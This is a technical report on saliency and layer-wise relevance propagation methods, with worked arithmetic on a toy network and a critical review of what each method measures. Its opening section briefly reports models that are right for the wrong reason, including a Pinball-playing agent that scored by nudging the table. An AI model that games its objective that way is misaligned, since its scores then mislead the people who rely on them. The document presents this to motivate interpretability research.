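# Visualising how information flows through deep networks with forward and backward relevance propagation

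## What relevance maps show and how a network computes its score

A relevance map shows how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a neural network. For a photograph that an image classifier labels "horse", the map holds one number per pixel. Researchers usually draw it as a coloured image over the photograph, with red for pixels that raised the output for "horse" and blue for pixels that lowered it. For a text, the map holds one number per word. To make the map, a researcher runs the trained network forward on the input, picks one output, and sends a signal from that output back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels or words. This doesn't change the network. Each map describes one output for one input, so a different photograph, or a different class for the same photograph, needs a new map.

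### Models that are right for the wrong reason

Safety researchers want these maps because a good test score does not show what a model relied on. This problem is usually called Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces, and he failed when he could not see them. A model does the same when it relies on a shortcut in its training data instead of the features people meant it to learn.

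*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 labelled photographs. One was a deep network and the other an older kind of model built on Fisher vectors (statistical summaries of local image features). Both had excellent test accuracy. In the deep network's maps, relevance lay on the horse and its rider. In the Fisher vector model's maps, most of it lay in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a small copyright tag that had previously gone unnoticed. The maps suggested that the Fisher vector model relied on this tag, and editing the images confirmed it. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs significantly weakened that model's "horse" output but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph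 of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The deep network also relied on a shortcut. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its maps by similarity, one group showed that it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make a picture square, which people inspecting the maps by eye had missed. A third model, a network trained on the Atari game Pinball, scored far above human players. Its maps put relevance on a few scoring switches and none on the flippers, because it had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled over a switch repeatedly, though that much nudging would probably end the game on a real table.

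### From pixels to class scores

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a set of units. A unit takes the activations of the units in the layer below (at the bottom, the pixel values), multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. Each product of an activation and a weight is a contribution. Most of the networks in this literature then apply a rectified linear function, ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one by zero:

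aₖ = ReLU(Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j in the lower layer, wⱼₖ is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit k, and bₖ is the bias of unit k. Training fixes the weights and biases, so only the activations change from input to input. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) write the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. This bias node doesn't change the result, but it lets us measure how much of the result came from the biases.

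Image networks use convolutional layers, which need fewer weights than ordinary layers. The weights form a small grid, called a filter, which slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The results form a new grid called a feature map or channel, so a layer with 96 filters has 96 channels. Max-pooling often follows. It divides a channel into small neighbourhoods and keeps only the largest activation in each, so that 1, 5, 2 and 0 become 5. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines an eight-layer network whose input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and, after pooling, outputs 96 channels of 55 by 55 activations. The top convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers, which feed into ordinary layers, where every unit connects to every unit in the layer below.

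The last of these layers produces one number per class, the class score. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Methods for making maps mostly start from the score, before the softmax. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the score to search for the image that maximises a class, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, so a search on the probability may have little to do with the class itself. The choice affects maps too. Samek and colleagues show a picture of a passenger car and a locomotive in which both add to the score for "passenger car". When they instead explain the log-odds of that class against all the others, the locomotive's contribution becomes negative.

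### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. The input is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The forward pass runs:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(4 − 1) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) = ReLU(2 + 1 + 1) = 4
- score A = 2h₁ − h₂ = 6 − 4 = 2
- score B = −h₁ + h₂ = −3 + 4 = 1

The network predicts class A, with a softmax probability of about 0.73. Only h₂ has a bias, the 1 at the end of its sum. Hidden unit h₁ contributes 6 to score A, and h₂ contributes −4.

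The gradient of score A is the rate at which the score changes with a small change in each input. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, computes it from the output downwards. Score A changes by 2 for each unit of change in h₁ and by −1 for each unit of change in h₂. Both hidden units received a positive sum, so their ReLUs pass these rates on unchanged; a ReLU whose sum was negative would have passed on zero. Multiplying by the weights of the first layer and adding over the two routes gives

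- for x₁: 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3
- for x₂: 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3

The gradient of A is therefore (3, −3). As a check, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 gives h₁ = 3.2, h₂ = 4.1 and a score of 2.3, which is 0.3 higher. In a convolutional network, the backward step works the same way but with the filter flipped. Max-pooling passes the whole gradient to the position that held the largest activation.

### Small changes, shares and removals

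People tend to read a relevance map as showing which inputs mattered. That can mean how the score would respond to a small change in an input, what share of the score comes from each input, or what would happen to the score if an input were removed. These three questions have different answers in the small network.

The gradient measures how small changes to the input would affect the score. Simonyan and colleagues used its absolute value as a map, because a large value marks a pixel that needs little change to affect the score a lot. In the small network, this map gives x₁ and x₂ the same value, 3, and drops the sign. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that a car detector's gradient shows what would make an image more or less a car, while the more basic question is what makes it a car at all. The gradient is also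 noisy in deep networks. When Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a widely used image network, the gradient for "barbell" fluctuated much faster than the score did.

Sharing out the score means finding numbers that add up to it. While both hidden units are active, the network reduces to one linear formula, A = 2(2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ + 1) = 3x₁ − 3x₂ − 1. For the actual inputs, x₁ contributes 6, x₂ contributes −3 and the bias −1, for a total of 2. Each input's share here is its gradient times its value. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the score of any ReLU network splits exactly this way if the biases get a share too.

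Shares that add up to the score are not necessarily sensible, however. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give a deliberately bad rule that divides the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. In the small network, x₁ would get 4/3 and x₂ would get 2/3. The sum is right, but x₂ appears as evidence for class A even though it lowers the score. Bach and colleagues want positive relevance to mean evidence for the class and negative relevance to mean evidence against it, but many divisions are possible even with this requirement.

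Removing an input requires choosing a baseline value to represent "absent", and zero is a common choice. With x₁ = 0, the sum in h₁ drops to −1, ReLU turns that into 0, h₂ falls to 2, and score A becomes −2. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 4 points, rather than by its share of 6, because ReLU stops h₁ from going below zero. With x₂ = 0, the score rises to 5, so x₂ has an effect of −3. This equals its share because both hidden units stay on.

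| | Gradient | Share of score A | Loss of score when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| x₂ = 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| bias node | – | −1 | – |

The effects of single removals do not add up either. Setting both inputs to zero lowers the score from 2 to −1, a loss of 3, but the losses from removing each input separately sum to 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that results for photographs also depend on how much is removed at once. Covering small patches with grey produced a scattered map of losses, and only larger patches brought out the main subject.

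Samek and colleagues show that in a linear model without biases, each input's share of the output equals the effect of removing that input, so differences between the two come from nonlinearity. Gradients can differ from both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 its gradient is 0, but setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

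Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, in general, no single map can show both how the score responds to small changes in the input and each input's share of the score. Such a map would have to stay the same wherever the network follows the same linear formula, as the gradient does, and a reader would have to be able to recover the score from the map and the input. The small network's formula has three numbers (3, −3 and −1), but a map over two inputs holds only two. If the bias of h₂ were 2 instead of 1, the gradient would still be (3, −3), but the score would be 1. Two maps that differ may therefore both be correct, and anyone who uses one needs to know what its method measures.

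### What "information" means here

Papers on these methods often describe information flowing through a network, where "information" usually means contribution to the score. Balu, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *A Forward-Backward Approach for Visualizing Information Flow in Deep Networks*, use "forward information" for the activations that an image produces and "backward information" for the class signal that they send down from the output. Neither is information in Claude Shannon's sense, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another over a distribution of cases.

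Some work does use Shannon's measure of information, and the titles are easy to confuse. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tracks how much information each layer contains about the input and the correct label, but it doesn't produce maps of individual images. *Restricting the Flow*, by Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), produces such maps by adding noise to the activations of a middle layer. The noise is adjusted for each image to let through as little information as possible while preserving the classification, and the map shows how much information remains in each region. In one example, monkeys' faces get up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets nearly none. A region at zero bits is provably unnecessary for the prediction, although the network may still use it when no noise is present. Relevance scores don't provide this guarantee, and they are measured in points of class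 score.

### From deconvolution to language models

The line of work in this report starts with the deconvolutional network that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013, which runs a convolutional network's operations in reverse to show which pattern of pixels produced a given hidden activation. They also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the output. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network instead identified the tennis ball that was still in view. The same year, Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient maps and showed that the deconvolutional network computes nearly the same thing, apart from its treatment of ReLU. Springenberg and colleagues followed in 2014 with a variant called guided backpropagation. Montavon and colleagues point out that deconvolution and guided backpropagation yield recognisable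 patterns, but their values do not add up to the score.

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. The method starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, down to the pixels. Its central requirement is that the shares in each layer add up to the class score. Landecker and colleagues had already proposed a propagation of this kind for hierarchical networks. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) extended LRP from images to text classifiers. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where much of the work took place, lists later versions for recurrent networks and for clustering on its page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*.

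Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, needed new rules, and Achtibat and colleagues introduced these in 2024 as AttnLRP. Recent papers use those rules within larger methods. *CRANE* (2026) scores the hidden units of multilingual language models by their relevance to output in a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes the relevance of every token (a word, a word fragment or a piece of an image) while the model runs, to reduce false statements in its answers.

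## Filtering a backward signal with forward activations

Backpropagation already filters the gradient using the forward pass, since a ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its unit was inactive. The methods in this section change that filter or add others, mostly to get less noisy pictures than the gradient gives.

### DeconvNet

To trace a single hidden activation, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in its layer to zero after the forward pass and send the remaining one down through their deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet. It repeats three steps on the way to the pixels:

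- Unpooling: during the forward pass, the method records where the largest activation in each pooling neighbourhood was. These records are known as switches. The backward signal goes to the recorded position and the other positions get zero. If the neighbourhood held 1, 5, 2 and 0 and the signal is 3, the result is 0, 3, 0 and 0.
- Rectifying: a ReLU replaces negative values of the backward signal by zero. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted their reconstructions to follow the same rule.
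- Filtering: the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, carry the signal to the layer below.

Only the rectifying step differs from the gradient, as Simonyan and colleagues showed. Write z for the sum that a unit received in the forward pass and R for the backward signal that reaches it from above:

- gradient: pass R on if z > 0, otherwise pass 0
- DeconvNet: pass R on if R > 0, otherwise pass 0

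For class A in the small network, the backward pass starts with 1 at score A and 0 at score B. The weights carry 2 to h₁ and −1 to h₂. DeconvNet replaces the −1 with zero, and the weights of h₁ turn the 2 into 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The map is therefore (4, −2), whereas the gradient was (3, −3). Hidden unit h₂ has no influence on the map, even though it lowers score A by 4 points.

DeconvNet's rule for the ReLU does not involve z, so the forward pass affects the map only through the pooling switches. The small network has no pooling, so its DeconvNet map is the same for every input. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, h₁ is off and score A is −2, but the map is still (4, −2).

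Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet mainly to study what channels respond to. The photographs that most strongly activated one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background. The projections also revealed artefacts in the second layer of an earlier network, caused by first-layer filters that moved across the image in steps of four pixels. Smaller filters and steps of two pixels removed the artefacts and improved accuracy.

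To check the projections, they covered parts of photographs with a grey square. When the square hid the region that appeared in a channel's projection, the channel's activity dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the projections show what activates a channel, but not that they show what determines the class decision. In one photograph, the strongest channel of the top convolutional layer responded to the text on a car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

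### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, trained an image network without any max-pooling. Such a network has no switches, and DeconvNet failed to produce sharp, recognisable pictures for its higher layers. Their explanation was that a single pattern can represent a unit in a low layer, whereas a unit in a high layer responds to many different images, so its picture has to draw on one image in particular. They therefore applied both conditions at each ReLU:

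- guided backpropagation: pass R on if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass 0

Pooling and convolution work as they do for the gradient. Both hidden units of the small network are active on the original input, so guided backpropagation gives the same (4, −2) as DeconvNet. The two methods differ when x₁ = 0. In that case, guided backpropagation blocks the signal at h₁ because the unit is off, and at h₂ because the signal is negative, which leaves a map of (0, 0). The gradient for this input is (−1, −1), so the inputs can affect the output even when the map is blank.

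*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant that shows only positive evidence. In this variant, a pixel can get a positive value only through a route of active units on which every step has a positive derivative. Under the original rule, x₂ in the small network can still receive −2 because no ReLU follows the last step down to the inputs.

The values 4 and −2 are rates of change along the routes that the filter leaves open. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 8 and −2, which add up to 6. This is the contribution of h₁ to score A, without the −4 from h₂. The unmultiplied values add up to 2, which equals score A only by coincidence. For class B, the same procedure gives (1, 1), which adds up to 2, but score B is 1.

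For a fair comparison, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their trained network so that DeconvNet would have switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, but DeconvNet failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they also tested a network trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. But they judged the pictures by their sharpness and did not test whether the highlighted pixels had influenced the output.

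### VisualBackProp

VisualBackProp does not use a class signal. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed it at NVIDIA for networks that steer cars, where the output is a single steering angle and the map must be computed fast enough to keep up with the video. They reasoned that deep layers contain mostly information relevant to the output, at a coarse resolution, while shallow layers contain fine detail along with much that is irrelevant.

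The method averages all channels of each convolutional layer, after the ReLU, into one grid. It enlarges the deepest grid to the size of the one below and multiplies the two position by position. It then enlarges the product and multiplies it by the next grid down, repeating this through the first layer. Finally, it enlarges the last product to the size of the image and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. To enlarge a grid, it runs a convolution backwards with the layer's filter size and step, but with every weight set to 1 and every bias to 0. The steering networks have no pooling layers. Their convolutions shrink the grid by moving two positions at a time, and the enlargement reverses this shrinking.

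The trained weights thus affect the map only through the activations they produce. If the two hidden units of the small network are treated as two channels at one position, their average is 3.5, and both inputs receive 3.5. The result is the same for class A and class B, and it does not show that x₂ lowers score A.

Bojarski and colleagues offer a theoretical justification. They define a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer by following every path from the pixel to that layer, and they compare this with what their method computes:

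- contribution: pixel value × Σ over paths of Π w·a/(a + b)
- VisualBackProp: c × pixel value × Σ over paths of Π a

Each product Π runs over the connections of a path. For each connection, w is its weight, a and b are the activation and bias of the unit it leads to, and c is a constant. They argue that the two formulas differ little when filters are small, because few paths then lead from a pixel. This is hard to accept in general, since the missing factor includes the sign of every weight. They leave open whether the formulas rank pixels in nearly the same order. Even the exact contribution covers the network only up to the last convolutional layer, and so omits the later layers that compute the output.

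On road images, VisualBackProp's maps lay mostly on lane markings. When the left marking disappeared between two frames, the highlighted area moved to the right one. The maps looked very similar to those from LRP and took 2.0 milliseconds each, compared with 24.6 for LRP. Bojarski and colleagues compared them by eye and noted that no standard measure existed. The lack of a class signal may matter little for a network with one output, but it means VisualBackProp can't show why a classifier favoured one class over another.

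### Forward-Backward Interpretability

Balu and colleagues kept the class signal and made the filter depend on how large the activations are, where guided backpropagation only asks whether they are positive. Their method, Forward-Backward Interpretability, starts from a vector ẑ with one entry per class. The entry for the predicted class is the largest of all the class scores, and every other entry is the smallest. For each fully connected layer, the method then computes

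â = Wᵀ(ẑ − b)

Here W holds the layer's weights and b its biases, ẑ is the backward signal at the layer's output, and â is the signal at its input. Subtracting b undoes the bias addition, and the transposed matrix Wᵀ sends the signal back along the same connections. Balu and colleagues loosely call this operation an adjoint and use it as an approximate inverse.

The approximation can be poor. In the small network, applying the formula to the true hidden activations, 3 and 4, gives (9, 0), but the actual input was (2, 1). However, the method is mainly meant to find locations, so it uses the backward values to decide which units to keep.

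At each ReLU, the method applies a ReLU to the backward signal, as in DeconvNet. It then multiplies each unit's backward value by its forward activation and keeps the backward value only if the product exceeds a threshold τ. Kim, Koo and colleagues use a similar product in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) and show why neither factor is enough on its own. If the activations in the formula a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the largest activation, a₁, adds only 3 to the result, and a₄, which has the largest weight, adds nothing. The largest product is 10a₂, which adds 20.

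Convolutional layers use flipped filters, as in DeconvNet. At the top convolutional layer, the method also ranks the backward channels by their total activation and keeps only the top k. At a pooling layer, it copies the backward value to every position in the neighbourhood and takes the smaller of the copy and the forward activation at each one. With a backward value of 3 and forward activations of 1, 5, 2 and 0, the result is 1, 3, 2 and 0. DeconvNet would keep only the 3, but Balu and colleagues wanted to avoid overly sparse maps.

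The small network has no convolutions or pooling, so only the start, the adjoint and the mask apply. With a threshold of 5, the backward pass for class A runs:

- start: 2 for class A (the largest score) and 1 for class B (the smallest)
- h₁: 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3
- h₂: (−1) × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0
- mask: 3 × 3 = 9 for h₁ and 0 × 4 = 0 for h₂, so only h₁ stays
- subtracting the biases 0 and 1: 3 for h₁ and −1 for h₂
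- x₁: 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5
- x₂: (−1) × 3 + 1 × (−1) = −4
- mask: 5 × 2 = 10 for x₁ and −4 × 1 = −4 for x₂, so only x₁ stays

The method doesn't require conservation, the property that relevance adds up to the same total at every layer. The values 5 and −4 add up to 1, while score A is 2, and the last mask leaves only the 5. Hidden unit h₂ still affects the result after the mask removes it, because the formula subtracts h₂'s bias. Without that subtraction, the inputs would get 6 and −3.

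The threshold is a fixed number, so its effect depends on the scale of the activations. A threshold of 10 would also remove h₁ and leave the map empty.

| Method | At a ReLU | At max-pooling | At a convolution | (x₁, x₂) for class A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | passes the signal if the unit was active | sends it to the position of the maximum | flipped filter | (3, −3) |
| DeconvNet | passes the signal if it is positive | sends it to the position of the maximum | flipped filter | (4, −2) |
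| Guided backpropagation | passes the signal if it is positive and the unit was active | sends it to the position of the maximum | flipped filter | (4, −2) |
| VisualBackProp | multiplies by the averaged activations | no pooling in the steering networks | filter with all weights 1 | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Forward-Backward Interpretability | passes the signal if it is positive and its product with the activation exceeds τ | copies it, then takes the minimum with the activation | flipped filter | (5, −4), keeps only x₁ |

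Balu and colleagues tried the method on VGG-16, using the network's top-ranked class for each image. They kept the top 50% of filters and set the threshold to 10. Their pictures looked less noisy than those from guided backpropagation. The pictures lost important features when they kept only about 10% of the filters, and became too noisy when they kept nearly all of them. With all filters and no threshold, the output was close to DeconvNet's.

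This evidence is thin, because a threshold removes faint pixels whether or not the network used them. A less noisy picture need not be a more faithful one, and Balu and colleagues report no measurement of faithfulness. They also present their method as needing less computation than DeconvNet, which they say must solve a sparse recovery problem at every layer, but the 2013 DeconvNet procedure needs only unpooling, rectifying and filtering. They concede that the user has to choose k well, and that the filters that contribute to one class may have similar activations for another. They left the separation of classes to later work.

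### Why the pictures look like the input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the clean pictures of objects produced by DeconvNet and guided backpropagation could come from the image itself and have little to do with the network's decision. They began with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, a fully connected layer and random weights throughout. They derived that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image if this network has enough filters, even though the network has learned nothing about any class.

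The argument works patch by patch. Let y be a patch of the image, wᵢ the filters, and vᵢ the backward signal that reaches filter i at that patch. Guided backpropagation gives the patch the value

Σᵢ ReLU(vᵢ) · wᵢ, taken over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0

With many filters, this sum is close to the average of ReLU(vᵢ) times the average active filter, up to a constant. Random filters point in all directions, but those active on y all lie within 90° of it, so their average points in the direction of y. The sum therefore reproduces an image of each patch. The class affects the sum only through the average of ReLU(vᵢ), which is the same for every class when the weights are random.

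The gradient keeps the negative vᵢ, so its average is zero and only noise remains. DeconvNet also leaves noise, because it includes the inactive filters, whose average cancels that of the active ones. With max-pooling, however, DeconvNet recovers the image with some texture-like artefacts, because the switches mostly select positions where a filter was active.

Small filters make the recovery easy, because the number of filters needed grows with filter size. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours would bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a random network with 4,096 fully connected hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the image, the fully connected network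 did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The theory is less exact for trained networks. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the backward signal recovers only part of the image. Nie and colleagues explain why the class makes so little difference by assuming that all units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 send back nearly the same picture. They support this by comparing the weights of two such units, which is weak evidence.

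Their experiments on the trained network are more convincing. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed far more than those from DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, which made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the other two hardly changed. The guided backpropagation map also hardly changed when they gave the fully connected layers random weights.

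In the small network, guided backpropagation gives (4, −2) for class A and (1, 1) for class B, so the rule alone does not remove the class information. That information is lost in networks where the signal averages over many units.

### Does a threshold restore the class?

Kim and colleagues proposed RectGrad, a solution that closely resembles the mask of Balu and colleagues. RectGrad passes the gradient through a unit only if the product of the unit's activation and the backward signal exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of the products in each layer, usually the 98th, so it adapts to the scale of the activations. At a threshold of zero, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative values removed at the end.

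They argued that the analysis by Nie and colleagues does not apply to RectGrad, because the product of an activation and a gradient does not follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold varies between layers. They also showed that RectGrad's maps changed a lot for many images altered to fool the network, but barely changed for some.

A method that falls outside a proof's assumptions can still be insensitive to the class. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested RectGrad at the recommended 98th percentile, along with DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. They found that the maps from all three methods did not depend on the parameters of later layers, which determine the prediction. They report that their results for guided backpropagation agree with the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

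Neither Nie and colleagues nor Sixt and colleagues tested Forward-Backward Interpretability. Its mask uses the same product as RectGrad, and without thresholds the method is close to DeconvNet, so it probably shares their weakness. Its starting vector and choice of filters might help, but this needs testing. A simple first check is to start the backward pass from two different classes on the same image and compare the maps.

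## Redistributing the class score from layer to layer

Bach and colleagues defined layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by two requirements, without specifying a formula. Each unit divides its relevance into portions, which they call messages, and sends one to each unit that feeds it. The messages leaving a unit must add up to its relevance, and a lower unit's relevance must be the sum of the messages it receives. Different rules can meet both requirements and still give different maps.

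### The basic rule

The simplest rule, which later papers call LRP-0, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to the contributions that the unit received in the forward pass. Let zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ be the contribution of unit j to unit k, and let zₖ be the whole sum in unit k before the ReLU, including the bias. The relevance of unit j is then

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

The full procedure has five steps:

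1. Run the network forward and store all activations.
2. Give the chosen class a relevance equal to its score, and all other classes zero.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, using the fractions zⱼₖ / zₖ.
4. Add up what each lower unit receives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer down to the input.

The bias node receives the fraction bₖ / zₖ of unit k's relevance and passes none of it further back. The ReLU needs no separate step. An active unit's activation equals its sum, so its relevance carries over unchanged. An inactive unit contributed nothing to the layer above, so it has no relevance to pass on. At max-pooling, the position with the largest activation receives all the relevance.

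Conservation follows in two lines, if j runs over the lower units and the bias node:

Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ
= Σₖ Rₖ · (Σⱼ zⱼₖ) / zₖ = Σₖ Rₖ

The last step holds because the contributions to unit k, together with its bias, add up to zₖ. Each layer's total includes the bias relevance from all higher layers.

For class A in the small network, the backward pass runs:

- start: 2, the score of class A
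- h₁: (6 / 2) × 2 = 6
- h₂: (−4 / 2) × 2 = −4
- from h₁, whose sum was 4 − 1 = 3: (4 / 3) × 6 = 8 to x₁ and (−1 / 3) × 6 = −2 to x₂
- from h₂, whose sum was 2 + 1 + 1 = 4: (2 / 4) × (−4) = −2 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the bias node
- x₁: 8 − 2 = 6
- x₂: −2 − 1 = −3
- bias node: −1

The total relevance is 2 at every layer. Input x₂ gets negative relevance through both hidden units because it lowers h₁, the unit that supports class A, and raises h₂, the unit that counts against it.

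### Why this equals gradient times input

The values 6, −3 and −1 are the same shares that came from writing the small network as one linear formula, where each input's share was its gradient times its value. This is true of LRP-0 in any ReLU network. To see why, divide each unit's relevance by its activation and call the result Qⱼ = Rⱼ / aⱼ. Dividing both sides of the rule by aⱼ gives

Qⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · Rₖ / zₖ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · Qₖ, taken over the active units k

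The second step uses the fact that aₖ = zₖ when a ReLU is active. The result is the chain rule that backpropagation uses to compute gradients. The starting values also agree, since the score divided by itself is 1, and so is the gradient of the score with respect to itself. Q is therefore the gradient at every layer, and R is the gradient times the activation. Q is undefined for a unit with an activation of zero, but both methods give that unit a relevance of zero.

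In the small network, h₁ gives 6 / 3 = 2 and h₂ gives −4 / 4 = −1, the same rates that backpropagation computed. The inputs give 6 / 2 = 3 and −3 / 1 = −3, which are the components of the gradient (3, −3).

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved the equivalence by applying the rule to two layers in a row, where the activation of the middle layer cancels. Their proof requires the denominator to include the bias. They state the result for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is too broad. For example, a unit whose output rises with z up to 1 and then stays there is piecewise linear. At z = 2 its gradient is 0, but LRP-0 still passes relevance through it.

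Ancona and colleagues give the more exact statement. They proved by induction from the output downwards that LRP-0 follows the chain rule with one change. Where the gradient multiplies by the slope f′(z) of the activation function, LRP-0 multiplies by the ratio f(z) / z. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. For other functions, they can be far apart:

- tanh at z = 2: the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48
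- a sigmoid at z = 0.01: the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50

The sigmoid's ratio is so large because its output is 0.5 when z is zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with only a small stabilising term in the denominator did not produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid units, because the relevance concentrated on a few inputs.

The equivalence makes the LRP-0 map of a ReLU network easier to compute, because it takes only an ordinary backward pass and a multiplication by the input. This also avoids dividing by sums close to zero, which can cause numerical errors. For other activation functions, Ancona and colleagues change only the software's gradient routine, replacing the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input.

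The equivalence also affects how to read the early papers. Bach and colleagues presented LRP as a method that doesn't use gradients, but they used the basic rule for their maps of handwritten digits, so the maps from their ReLU networks are gradient times input. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) compared LRP with the size of the gradient without multiplying the gradient by the input, so any difference between the two could come partly from the multiplication. Ancona and colleagues note that multiplying by the input often makes maps sharper, and that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself.

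LRP-0 also inherits the gradient's noise in deep networks, a problem known as shattered gradients. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image network. The next section covers other propagation rules, which deliberately depart from the gradient.

### What happens to the biases

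In the small network, a quarter of the relevance of h₂ goes to its bias. A map over the inputs has no position for this part of the score, and the papers handle it in different ways.

Bach and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, so the bias absorbs a share of the relevance. They say this share can be returned to the inputs if necessary, and in an example with a linear classifier they divide the bias equally among the inputs. Samek, Binder and colleagues print the rule without the bias in the denominator, so the inputs receive all of the relevance. The denominator for h₂ is then 3 instead of 4, and x₁ receives −2.67 from h₂ instead of −2.

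| Treatment of the bias | x₁ | x₂ | Bias node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own share (LRP-0) | 6 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| left out of the denominator | 5.33 | −3.33 | – | 2 |
| divided equally among the inputs | 5.5 | −3.5 | – | 2 |

The differences are small here because the bias is small. But suppose a unit receives contributions of 0.02 and −0.01 and has a bias of 1. Its activation is 1.01, nearly all from the bias. If its relevance is also 1.01 and the rule ignores the bias, the inputs receive 2.02 and −1.01, about a hundred times what they contributed. The resulting map still adds up to the class score, but it shows strong evidence for and against the class where there was almost none. Dividing the bias equally avoids this inflation, but it gives relevance to inputs that contributed nothing.

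A bias node keeps the inputs' shares at their actual size and shows the rest of the relevance separately. In a ReLU network, the total bias relevance is the class score minus the sum of the map, which in the small network is 2 − 3 = −1. This number is worth reporting next to the map because, when it is large compared with the score, the coloured image alone explains the score poorly. Separate bias nodes for each layer also show where in the network the bias relevance arose.

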